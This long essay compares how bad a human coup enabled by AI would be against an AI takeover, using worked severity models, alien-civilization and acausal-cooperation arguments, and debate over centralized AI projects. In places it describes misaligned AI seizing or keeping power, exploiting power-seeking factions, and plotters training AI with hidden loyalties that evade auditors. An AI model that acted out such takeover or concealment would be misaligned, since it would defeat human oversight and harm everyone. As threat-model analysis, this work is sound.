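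The group could try to prevent this by building AI that obeys only orders most members approve and refuses to help anyone overthrow the rest. This would work only if no member had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to him.

### How large a group resembles a public?

A group of independent members needs about 3/*p* people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with a given trait, where *p* is the share of possible rulers who have the trait. That means about 30 rulers if 10 percent of possible rulers care about the general good in the right way, 300 if 1 percent do, and 30,000 if one in 10,000 does.

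A larger group can also support the common good without members who care about it a great deal, provided that most care a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who each want copies of themselves but also place some small value on happy civilizations. If ten rulers agree to switch all their spending to happy civilizations, each gets ten units of civilization for every unit of copies they give up. The deal is worthwhile for them only if they value a unit of civilization more than a tenth as much as a unit of copies. If a million people make the same agreement, the threshold falls to a millionth. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the common good, in which case ten rulers would be far too few.

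Each person would still prefer that the others contribute, so Forethought favours a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Without an arrangement like this, dividing power can turn out worse than having one ruler. Suppose everyone wants 5 of the 100 units for himself and would give the rest to the common good. A lone ruler would give 95 units, but ten rulers together would give only 50. If each wanted only a planet or two out of a whole galaxy, the difference would be negligible.

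*The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book about how leaders keep power, gives a different reason why numbers matter. A leader who depends on a few supporters can keep them happy with private rewards. A leader who depends on millions can't make them all rich, and so has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools. Ten co-rulers are few enough to buy each other off and ignore everyone else. A much larger group might be able to do the same if it had the resources of a galaxy, because it could give private rewards to millions of supporters.

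Even 30,000 rulers would leave more than 99.999 percent of humanity without a say. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future might accept this if the group was varied enough and traded well, but anyone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves would object to 30,000 rulers for much the same reason as to one.

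## Do alien civilizations or acausal cooperation change the ranking?

If humanity dies out and nothing replaces it, an alien civilization might later reach the galaxies humans might have settled and build something worthwhile there. An AI that expands into space would take those galaxies first, but so would an expanding human regime. The possibility of aliens therefore changes how either takeover compares with extinction more than it changes which takeover is worse.

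| Outcome on Earth | Who uses distant resources if there are no aliens | Who uses them if aliens are expanding too |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with no successor | Nobody | Aliens, later |
| Human takeover, and the regime expands | The regime | The regime, as far as the aliens' border |
| AI takeover, and the AI expands | The AI | The AI, as far as the aliens' border |
| Either takeover, but the ruler stays on Earth | Nobody | Aliens, later |

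A dictator who never leaves Earth wastes nearly all the resources humanity could have reached, unless aliens would use them instead. In that case, he keeps only one planet from them.

### How common are expanding civilizations?

Nobody has seen aliens, so estimates of their number rely on indirect reasoning. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet each other.

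The model assumes that life has to pass several *hard steps* before it can produce such a civilization. Each step is so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of *n*, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance.

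This makes humans look strangely early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and that species like ours can arise only in places they haven't reached yet.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilizations appear by assuming that they typically begin around our own date. It infers how fast they expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. If they spread slowly, we should see huge altered regions, but if they spread at close to the speed of light, they would usually arrive soon after they became visible. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, each will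 eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Most stars would still be burning then, so the aliens would find plenty to use when they arrived.

Critics have attacked most parts of this. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) draws on how life and Earth's surface changed together to argue that beings like humans were a more predictable result of evolution than the hard-steps model implies. The astronomer David Kipping likewise suggests that intelligence may be almost inevitable given a few billion years, and that civilizations like ours hardly ever become grabby. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that, unless planets like ours are extremely rare, intelligent life would then arise around an enormous number of the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe. Nearly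 all of those civilizations would have to refrain from expanding.

We may also be early because planets around long-lived stars aren't habitable. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson accepts that our early date would be strong evidence for this if aliens were too rare to set a deadline. He maintains that a deadline explains the date just as well. That seems fair, so our date alone can't show that aliens are coming.

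The lack of visible signs of aliens is also hard to interpret. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without making changes visible from far away. If so, we would have less reason to think that no aliens are coming, or to trust the estimate of how fast they travel.

### Would aliens use the resources as well as we would?

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) examines how much value the universe would lose if humanity never spread through space. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, a post in the same series, Riché guesses that other civilizations would eventually take 84 percent of the resources humanity would have used and get 90 percent as much value from each unit. Together, these guesses imply that other civilizations would replace about 75 percent of the value of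 humanity's expansion, so the universe would lose about a quarter of it.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* makes the case for the 90 percent figure. Whoever shapes a space-faring civilization has won a series of contests between kinds of life, planets, species, regions, countries, companies and finally individuals. Riché expects these contests to have similar winners everywhere, such as social, land-dwelling species whose members are good at learning from each other. Some causes of human cooperation should also operate on other planets. Relatives share genes, neighbours return favours, helpful individuals gain a good reputation, and cooperative groups outcompete uncooperative ones.

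The post doesn't review the arguments on the other side, and much of the similarity it finds between humans and aliens comes from our ignorance about both. If we can't predict what either would do with a galaxy, our best guesses about them will be close even if the actual futures are very different. Riché's 80 percent interval runs from aliens using resources a quarter as well as humans to twice as well.

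A takeover gives us bad news about Earth that may not apply to anyone else. Suppose that every civilization has a 50 percent chance of a future worth 90 out of 100 and a 50 percent chance of one worth 10. Before anything goes wrong, we should expect 50 from ourselves and 50 from aliens. Once a bad ruler has taken over the Earth, we should expect much less than 50 from ourselves but perhaps still 50 from them. (We should lower our estimate for aliens too if the takeover shows that alignment is hard, since they have probably lost control of their own AIs.)

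If aliens recover 84 percent of the resources and their futures are worth 50 on average, they achieve 42 of the 100 possible points. Extinction then has a severity of 58 instead of 100. If an expanding human regime has a severity of 80 and an expanding AI has one of 90, both takeovers are now worse than extinction, although they would be better than extinction if there were no aliens. Either way, human takeover is 10 points better than AI takeover.

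This changes if one ruler is more likely to stay at home. A ruler who does so has about the same severity as extinction.

| | Human takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruler expands | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Average severity without aliens | 82 | 95 |
| Average severity with aliens | 78 | 74 |

The ranking reverses here because the AI more often leaves the galaxies to aliens who would use them better. The 50 percent comes from Riché's illustrative model, but it is probably too high for an AI that has taken over. Riché's reasons for it mostly concern AIs that destroy humanity and then don't survive, which would be extinction rather than takeover. This could happen because killing everyone may take less ability than running an economy without them. An AI in lasting control of the Earth could use more resources for almost any ambitious goal, so I expect it to expand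 about as often as a human ruler, and perhaps more often.

### Who would be the better neighbour?

A ruler who expanded would eventually meet aliens who were expanding too. Hanson and colleagues don't assume what happens then, and say that neighbours might fight or keep a peaceful border. If contact mattered only in the outer 1 percent of a spherical region's radius, it would affect about 3 percent of the volume. To change the ranking much, contact would have to affect the interior too, for example through a long war, a large trade or a threat.

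Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a reason to expect humans to fight less than a misaligned AI would. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred, whereas a misaligned AI might want more resources. A ruler who wants a copy of himself in every galaxy would not share most people's preference. Bostrom also raises the possibility that alignment failures across the universe nearly all produce AIs with the same goal, in which case a misaligned AI might cooperate very well with its neighbours.

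Civilizations could also threaten each other. An AI that valued paperclips could threaten to torture minds that kinder aliens cared about, while a human ruler who cared about people would be vulnerable to such threats.

### What evolution elsewhere suggests about rulers here

If Riché is right that evolution tends to produce cooperation, human kindness is less of an accident than it might seem. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI's values, because an AI in training has no relatives to protect and no neighbours who might return a favour. Riché quotes the opposing view that aliens could value almost anything, but even on that view, minds that didn't evolve could have a still wider range of values. This supports trusting a human ruler more than an AI.

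The argument is weaker for AIs that learn from human writing, because they can learn traits that evolution produced without evolving themselves. Evolution also produced selfishness, which Davidson thinks developers can avoid rewarding. It produced pain too, and Riché suggests that species everywhere may suffer more from urgent threats than they enjoy routine rewards, because this imbalance helps them survive. Someone who designs a mind from scratch could leave the imbalance out.

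The contests Riché describes also don't favour the kindest members of a species. Riché expects those who shape a civilization's future to be more likely than others to seek power or status, so we may learn little about a ruler from how kind the average member is.

### Cooperation without contact

A ruler might still take into account aliens too distant ever to meet. In *acausal cooperation*, agents who cannot communicate or affect each other cooperate by reasoning about how the others decide.

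Suppose Mia and Leo are in separate rooms, and each can either keep $1 or give the other $3. Whatever Leo does, Mia ends up a dollar richer if she keeps hers, and the same is true of Leo. But if both keep the money, they get $1 each, and if both give, they get $3 each. Now suppose Mia knows that Leo thinks very much as she does, so that there is a probability *p* that he makes the same choice. She can expect:

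- if she gives: 3*p*
- if she keeps: 1 + 3(1 − *p*)

Giving is better if *p* is more than two thirds. Mia's choice doesn't cause Leo's, but it is evidence about what Leo chooses, because similar reasoning produces both choices. *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* (Gloor, 2017) explains that the two situations need to match only in ways that could affect the decision, such as the payoffs. Mia's button could be red and Leo's blue, for example.

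*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this to the whole universe, or to many universes if they exist. A large enough universe contains other agents who reason as we do but want different things. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. A civilization that hates torture wherever it happens might build a few temples for distant beings who want temples everywhere, and those beings might avoid torture in return, though neither could check that the other had done its part.

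Bostrom goes further and argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation we live in. He thinks they may have norms that we would have both moral and selfish reasons to follow. He compares us to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The traveller should respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to shut it.

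### Which ruler would take part?

A ruler can gain from distant agents only if he cares about distant places. A dictator who wants palaces and a long life can't get either from another universe. An AI that wants paperclips to exist, no matter where, could gain a lot, because distant agents could make some. But an AI that wants a high score for itself has as little to gain as the dictator. Bostrom notes that superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves may be of little use to one another. The exception would be if the ruler were in a simulation, since whoever ran it could reward or punish even a selfish ruler directly.

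Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what cosmic norms require and why anyone should follow them. A human ruler could ask his own superintelligence, and Davidson thinks he could then handle acausal trade as well as an AI would. But even a ruler who usually listened might refuse if it advised him to give a tenth of his galaxies to the projects of beings he will never meet, because beings like him may be doing the same elsewhere.

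Winning could also make either ruler less cooperative. Bostrom points out that some selfish reasons to follow norms depend on uncertainty, much as people choose fairer rules when they don't know which side they will be on. A ruler that already controls a galaxy would have less of this uncertainty, and so less selfish reason to follow the norms.

If a ruler, human or AI, did take part, some of its resources would serve a wider range of values. Suppose it spends 30 percent of them on a compromise among many distant agents, whose outcome has a severity of 50. A human regime that would otherwise score 80 then scores 71, and an AI that would otherwise score 90 scores 78. If both cooperate, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If only the AI cooperates, it ends up slightly better than the human regime, at 78 against 80.

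The compromise might not be good by our standards. Bostrom allows that the cosmic host may consist mostly of AIs produced by failed alignment, in which case cooperating with it could mean making more paperclips. I think cooperation is more likely to help where an AI would have to give up very little. An AI that didn't care whether others suffered might still design workers that felt no pain, if this took almost no extra resources and enough distant agents wanted it to.

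Acausal trade could also answer an objection to having a single ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a dictator would have nobody to trade with, but Wei Dai points out that a dictator might still trade acausally. Dai worries more about a decentralized world, where competition could derail the philosophical progress people would need to understand such trades. He expects persuasion by AI to replace human debate, and thinks a ruler wise enough to care about his own moral progress could set up something better. That much wisdom is a lot to expect of a ruler, and a divided world would at least have more than one chance to get the philosophy right.

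### How much weight can this bear?

Whether Mia should give away her dollar depends on an unsettled dispute about rationality. Under *causal decision theory*, she should choose the act with the best effects, so she should keep the dollar even if Leo is an exact copy of her. She should give it away under *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Anyone who accepts the causal theory has no reason to cooperate with agents they can't affect.

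Riché's 84 percent depends on the same dispute, because it assumes that we control our exact copies' choices as well as our own. Universes with many civilizations contain more copies of us, so our choices count for more there, and aliens in those universes would recover most of what we left. On the causal theory, our choices matter most in a universe we have to ourselves, where aliens would recover very little. The severity of extinction would then be much closer to 100 than to 58.

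Even if we accept the evidential theory, a dictator or a misaligned AI may not think enough like anyone else for its choices to be good evidence about theirs. Supporters can answer that a large universe contains so many agents that even very weak correlations add up, but nobody knows how weak they are. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's proposal assumes too much about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. It also raises the possibility that the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on this kind of cooperation lists work from 2017 to 2025 but says the topic is "not currently one of our research priorities".

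Even the better-developed estimates cover too wide a range to guide a decision. If aliens recover 84 percent of the resources, Riché's interval for how well they would use them implies that humanity's absence could leave the universe with anywhere from 79 percent less value than our expansion would have created to 68 percent more.

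## How much of the future's value would each outcome lose?

When Davidson announced Forethought's report on coups in 2025, he wrote that the case for working on them is strong "even if human takeover is 1/10 as bad as AI takeover". This seems to be the closest anyone has come to publishing a comparison of the two losses, but he was granting the figure for the sake of argument, not estimating it, and he didn't say what he was comparing either outcome with. One reader took him to mean that human takeover loses 10 percent of the future's value and AI takeover loses about 100 percent, but losses of 5 and 50 percent would fit the remark equally well.

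In his research note, Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse, but he gives no number there either. In an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he ranked coups "second behind AI takeover" in importance, a ranking that combines likelihood with severity. He ranked them above AI takeover once he allowed for how few people work on them.

Two people in a forum exchange, apparently from 2023, gave numbers for AI takeover but not for dictatorship. One guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value that human control would, a loss of 70 to 90 percent. The other scored aligned AI at 100 percent and unaligned AI at 15 percent if built immediately. This person gave aligned AI built a century later only 50 percent, because they cared about the people, communities and values that exist now. They added that they hadn't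 thought much about the exact numbers.

Carlsmith, Shulman, Finnveden and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have written about related questions, but none of them seems to have published an estimate of how much of the future's value either kind of takeover would lose. MacAskill has given numbers for the future as a whole, but not for takeovers.

### Compared with what?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a scale that makes such figures easier to compare. Extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99 percent of the ways they could go. A future scores 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Any future that scores above 0.9 counts as near-best. A future that scores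 *v* has a severity of 100 × (1 − *v*).

The size of a loss also depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a world without a takeover would achieve 10 percent of the best feasible value, a human takeover would achieve 9 percent, and an AI takeover would achieve nothing. Compared with the world without a takeover, human takeover loses 1 percentage point and AI takeover loses 10, so human takeover is one tenth as bad. Compared with the best feasible future, they lose 91 and 100 points, so they are almost equally bad.

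The forum guess of 10 to 30 percent also has to be converted to this scale, because it is a share of what human control would achieve. If human control would achieve only 10 percent of the best feasible value, the AI would achieve 1 to 3 percent, and its takeover would have a severity of 97 to 99.

*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, which discusses Forethought's essay series, cautions that low-scoring futures need not be barren or hollow. Even our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

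### How demanding is the best future?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, do almost anything they like, and have ended war and restored nature. They argue that this world, which most people would probably call close to perfect, could still miss most of the value available because of mistakes that nobody living there would notice. Its people might own digital minds, or ban the most valuable experiences as most countries ban recreational drugs. Or they might fill space with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships, and whose lives would be nearly worthless if a good life requires those things.

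A toy model shows how a few such mistakes could compound. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The average value of the future is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 percent of the others has a value of about 0.48, while one better than 75 percent has a value of only 0.034, or 7 percent as much. As in the earlier example of fragile value, multiplying the factors probably exaggerates the damage a single failure does.

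If value grows in proportion to resources, the scale of the universe makes an ideal future harder to achieve. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an otherwise ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of a galaxy to be far better than most good ones. They mention a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about the best uses of a galaxy, but it suggests that the best experiences could be far better than very good ones.

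Value might instead level off as good things accumulate. In one of their illustrations, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on views of this kind and 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing. For utopia to score this well, the levelling off has to apply to the difference humanity makes, not just to the value of the whole universe. If there are a vast number of alien civilizations, humanity adds only a tiny fraction of the total, and over such a small range any smooth curve is nearly straight, so value would still grow almost in proportion to what humanity adds.

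Even then, much depends on whether we subtract suffering before or after value levels off. Suppose one happy star system gets us halfway to the upper limit on good, and one miserable star system gets us halfway to an equally large limit on bad. If we apply the limits separately, a tyrant who made one star system miserable would cancel half the value of an otherwise happy universe. If we subtract the bad from the good first, that star system would hardly matter. So the argument that distance would confine a tyrant's cruelty is much less reassuring if the limits apply separately.

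The demanding view implies that if common-sense utopia scores less than 0.6, we should give it up for a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive, but reply that views which avoid it have strange consequences too. On the view that subtracts first, for instance, a million galaxies of misery can exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, and adding one happy star system then turns a future no better than extinction into a great one. Someone who refuses to gamble with everyone's lives might reasonably accept that oddity.

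If the best future is as demanding as they think, both takeovers have severities close to 100. The gap between them is therefore narrow and depends heavily on small chances that a ruler would aim at the best future and reach it.

### A worked comparison

The expected loss from each takeover depends on how likely it is to lead to each of four kinds of future. The probabilities below are invented, and a near-best future counts as the full 100.

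| Future | Value | Human takeover | AI takeover if alignment is hard | AI takeover if alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best | 100 | 3 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| Mediocre | 5 | 80 percent | 20 percent | 70 percent |
| Empty | 0 | 16 percent | 78.5 percent | 24.5 percent |
| Terrible | −100 | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

"Mediocre" includes worlds that are pleasant to live in but waste most of their resources. The human column stays the same throughout, so that only one thing changes at a time. Human takeover has an expected value of

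0.03 × 100 + 0.80 × 5 + 0.16 × 0 − 0.01 × 100 = 6

and therefore a severity of 94. The third set of assumptions below keeps the probabilities for hard alignment but gives suffering 100 times as much weight, so that a terrible future is worth −10,000.

| Assumptions | Severity of human takeover | Severity of AI takeover | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 94 | 98.5 | AI takeover |
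| Alignment is easy | 94 | 92 | Human takeover |
| Alignment is hard and suffering has great weight | 193 | 148 | Human takeover |

If alignment is hard, replacing every empty AI future with a mediocre one would lower the severity of AI takeover to about 94.6, still slightly worse than human takeover. But human takeover would be worse if the AI's chance of creating a near-best future rose from 1 percent to more than 5.5 percent and the chance of an empty future fell by the same amount.

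If alignment is easy, the ranking depends on how good a mediocre future is. The human ruler in this example is more likely to produce at least a mediocre future, while the AI is more likely to produce a near-best one, so human takeover is better if a mediocre future is worth more than 25. If it is worth 80, roughly the score of a common-sense utopia on the less demanding views, the severities are 34 for human takeover and 39.5 for AI takeover. If alignment is hard, the severity of AI takeover rises to 83.5, while that of human takeover stays at 34. People who accept these probabilities therefore have more reason to prefer a human ruler if they think a good future is easy to achieve than if they think it is hard.

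Giving more weight to suffering makes human rule the worse outcome in the hard case once a terrible future counts as more than ten times as bad as the best future is good. This happens only because the human ruler has a 1 percent chance of creating a terrible future, twice the AI's 0.5 percent. If a terrible future counts as 100 times as bad, AI takeover becomes worse again when the human's chance falls below 0.55 percent, or when near-misses raise the AI's above 0.95 percent. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities that precisely, so a person who gives suffering this much weight should not be confident in their ranking.

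Someone who is unsure how much weight suffering deserves can't simply average the results. A moral view tells us how large one loss is relative to another, but doesn't say how to compare its units with those of a rival view. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this matters with two options:

- a cautious one, with a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best kind of future and a 5 percent chance of extinction
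- a gamble, with a 70 percent chance of the best kind of future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia

If we assume that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every moral view, the gamble is far worse than extinction. If we instead match the views in pairs, based on what each pair seems to agree about, the gamble is much better than the cautious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because it makes the weight of a moral view depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers learned around the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, that shouldn't have led anyone to nearly ignore the view that more good is always better.

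### The loss to people now alive

For people now alive, the demanding best future hardly matters. Suppose that living free and prosperous scores 0, being comfortable but powerless scores 30, dying in the takeover scores 100, and living in torment scores 300. An average person's chances might be as follows:

| | Human takeover | AI takeover if alignment is hard | AI takeover if alignment is easy |
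|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but powerless | 85 percent | 29 percent | 89 percent |
| Dead | 10 percent | 70 percent | 10 percent |
| In torment | 5 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Average severity | 50.5 | 81.7 | 39.7 |

The ranking again depends on how hard alignment is, but the gaps are much wider than on the long-run scale. With these scores, AI takeover is worse if the AI's chance of killing an average person is above about 25 percent.

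People lose their freedom in either takeover, so it affects the comparison less than one might expect. If powerlessness scores 60 instead of 30, the gap in the hard case shrinks from about 31 points to 14, but AI takeover is still worse. The ranking reverses only if powerlessness scores above about 86, which would make living under a dictator nearly as bad as dying. Some people feel that way, and for them the main difference between the two takeovers is the risk of torment.

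### A baseline that is already flawed

Severity measures each takeover against the best feasible future, which we probably wouldn't reach even without a takeover. To find how much value we would lose, we should subtract the expected value of the future after a takeover from the expected value of the future without one.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Forethought reports that arguments about moral agreement and trade brought him closer to 10 percent, and that further analysis lowered his estimate to 5 to 10 percent. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, puts the odds of a near-best future "near one in ten". These are personal guesses, and they are not very independent, because Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, now works for Forethought and credits its essays with changing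 his mind.

If a world without a takeover would achieve 10 points out of 100, the losses in the long-run example become much smaller:

- human takeover loses 10 − 6 = 4 points
- AI takeover loses 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 points if alignment is hard
- AI takeover loses 10 − 8 = 2 points if alignment is easy

Measuring from the flawed baseline subtracts 90 points from every loss, which can't change which loss is larger but does change the ratio between them. In the hard case, human takeover has a severity of 94 and AI takeover 98.5, which look almost equally bad. Measured from the flawed baseline, the losses are 4 and 8.5 points, so AI takeover loses more than twice as much as human takeover.

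The baseline might also depend on how hard alignment is, because a free world has better prospects if its AI is trustworthy. If such a world would achieve 20 points when alignment is easy, human takeover would lose 14 of them and AI takeover would lose 12.

At the bottom of MacAskill's range, where the baseline is 5 points, the example implies that a human takeover would improve the future by one point. That is a reason to doubt the combination of inputs, since anyone so pessimistic about what billions of free people would do should probably also give a dictator less than a 3 percent chance of creating a near-best future.

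Extinction also destroys less value if the future we would otherwise get is flawed. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a 10 percent chance of extinction and, if we survive, a 10 percent chance of a near-best future, with all other futures worth 1 percent as much. If a near-best future is worth 100 points, survival is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 points, and the extinction risk lowers the expected value by 1.09 points. The post equates this with lowering the odds of a near-best future by 1.9 percent, but its inputs give about 1.2 percentage points. In this model, a dictator who killed nobody but cut those odds from 10 percent to 8 would do more long-run damage than the extinction risk.

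## Is centralized AI development worth its risk of human domination?

A *centralized project* is a single national or international effort that replaces competing developers of frontier AI. Supporters hope that such a project, with no rival about to overtake it, could pause for months to check that its AI is aligned. But whoever ran it would control the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor left to expose or resist them. Centralizing AI development would probably lower the risk of AI takeover but raise the risk of human takeover.

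### The break-even rule

Suppose that centralizing lowers the probability of AI takeover by *a* percentage points and raises the probability of human takeover by *b* points. If AI takeover loses *A* units of value and human takeover loses *H*, centralizing helps when

a × A > b × H, which is the same as H/A < a/b

If centralizing AI development lowers the probability of AI takeover by 5 percentage points but raises the probability of human takeover by 10, it helps only if human takeover is less than half as bad as AI takeover.

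*A* and *H* have to be measured as losses relative to a world with no takeover, because this trade makes such a world 5 points less likely. In the earlier example where alignment is hard, human takeover lost 4 units and AI takeover lost 8.5. The ratio of the human loss to the AI loss is 0.47, so centralizing just barely helps. Someone who used the severities of 94 and 98.5 instead would get a ratio of 0.95 and wrongly reject the trade. In the example where alignment is easy, human takeover lost 4 units and AI takeover lost 2, so to help, centralizing would have to prevent more than two AI takeovers for every human takeover it caused.

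When the result is close, small side effects can reverse it. In the hard case, the gain is 0.05 × 8.5 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.025 units. A single project might also make worlds without a takeover slightly worse, for example by giving the public weaker AI than competing companies would have sold. If the probability of no takeover is 80 percent and those worlds are 0.1 units worse, the expected loss is 0.08 units, over three times the gain.

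### Could a human takeover prevent something worse?

Davidson wrote in 2025 that work on preventing coups is worthwhile even if human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a human takeover would end the competition that causes most of the risk of AI takeover, so if it were also only a tenth as bad, it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. The commenter thought that anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10 percent should welcome a higher chance of human takeover, provided that human takeovers were as likely in worlds heading for AI takeover as in other worlds.

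Someone replied that this condition probably fails. A person plotting to seize power with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily have people monitor it, because most people would oppose the plan. A misaligned AI could therefore keep the power for itself. If the AI does hand power to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. On this view, most human takeovers would happen in worlds that would otherwise have had no takeover.

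We can state this as a condition. Let *q* be the share of the displaced worlds that would otherwise have ended in AI takeover. Human takeover is an improvement on average only if

q > H/A

If human takeover is a tenth as bad, *q* has to be more than 10 percent.

Suppose a hard world and an easy world are equally likely. Without a coup, AI has a 38 percent chance of taking over in the hard world and a 2 percent chance in the easy one. If human takeovers were equally likely in both worlds, *q*, the chance that AI would otherwise have taken over, would be 20 percent and the objection would succeed. But suppose plotters attempt coups equally often in both worlds, and the AI ends up with power instead of them after 90 percent of attempts in the hard world and 5 percent in the easy one. Then about nine in ten human takeovers happen in the easy world, *q* falls to about 5 percent, and human takeover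 makes things worse on average.

Nobody can guarantee that a coup attempt will put the human plotter in charge rather than the AI. If an AI takeover loses 10 units and a human takeover loses 1, the expected loss in this example is 2 units without a coup attempt and about 5.3 with an attempt that always leaves either the plotter or the AI in charge.

The person who gave this reply did think that AI takeover would be much less likely once a human had won. Another participant doubted even that. Other countries might still be racing, and a misaligned AI that had found a human leader useful for taking over one country might keep using him until it controlled the rest. A world that failed to prevent a coup, although almost nobody wanted one and sensible precautions existed, had probably neglected alignment too. The answer was that AI capable of a coup would already be very powerful, so a country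 with a big lead could soon end the international race as well, though not if the race was close. If *s* is the chance that an AI later takes power from the ruler, *q* has to be more than

(1 − s) × H/A + s

With *H/A* and *s* both at one tenth, the threshold rises from 10 to 19 percent.

Another reply defended Davidson's remark, arguing that preventing coups doesn't usually make AI takeover more likely. If the winner of a race can personally rule the world, the stakes are higher, so everyone races harder. Power-hungry people are also potential allies for a misaligned AI, which could help one faction against another and gain influence over both, as the conquistadors seem to have done. A plotter might also train AI to hide its loyalties from auditors, or carry out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it, and either would make a misaligned AI harder to stop.

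This reply allowed that centralization might be an exception. Its author guessed that a single project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. People worried about human takeover should therefore be wary of opposing centralized projects, and people worried about AI takeover should be wary of pushing for them, because reducing one risk this way could increase the other.

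### One western project or several?

Much of the debate is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralizing development would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much. Merging western companies' AGI projects would end the race between them, but regulation could slow that race too, and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

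A merger could make the race with China better or worse. By pooling its computing power, the West might gain a longer lead, which it could use to pause just before superintelligence, when caution matters most. But China might merge its own developers in response. If the American lead grew from six months to ten and China's merger then cut it by five, America would have less time for safety than before. China might also try harder to steal the AI, or blockade Taiwan to slow America down. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

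Commenters on the forum version gave two arguments for centralizing. One expected it to slow progress massively, which might give safety researchers more time. Another compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, so more projects mean more chances to draw a misaligned one. If five projects each have an independent 4 percent chance of producing an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent. But if the projects all use the same methods, they may share the same flaws and fail together, and the total risk could be close to 4 percent.

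Centralization has a clearer effect on the risk of human takeover, which it would increase. Competing companies have to sell good AI to keep up with each other, so the public gets powerful AI too. They also employ people with the skill to notice when a rival has made its AI secretly loyal to someone. A single project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and there would be fewer qualified outsiders to check them. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since several projects would have to share the president's attention.

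Theft of the AI matters too, because a thief could become the ruler. One project would be easier to guard than several and could get the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought therefore expects centralizing to help more against less capable thieves than against China.

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralizing AI development is probably bad overall because it concentrates power, though they are very unsure. They put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 percent, so centralizing could not reduce it by 10 percentage points. A reader who puts the risk at 50 percent could accept most of their other arguments and still favour a single project.

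Hadshar and Davidson think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep competing but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable AI. I find the second design more promising because it could slow the race without removing the competitors. A monopoly would share its models only as long as someone could make it follow the rules, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

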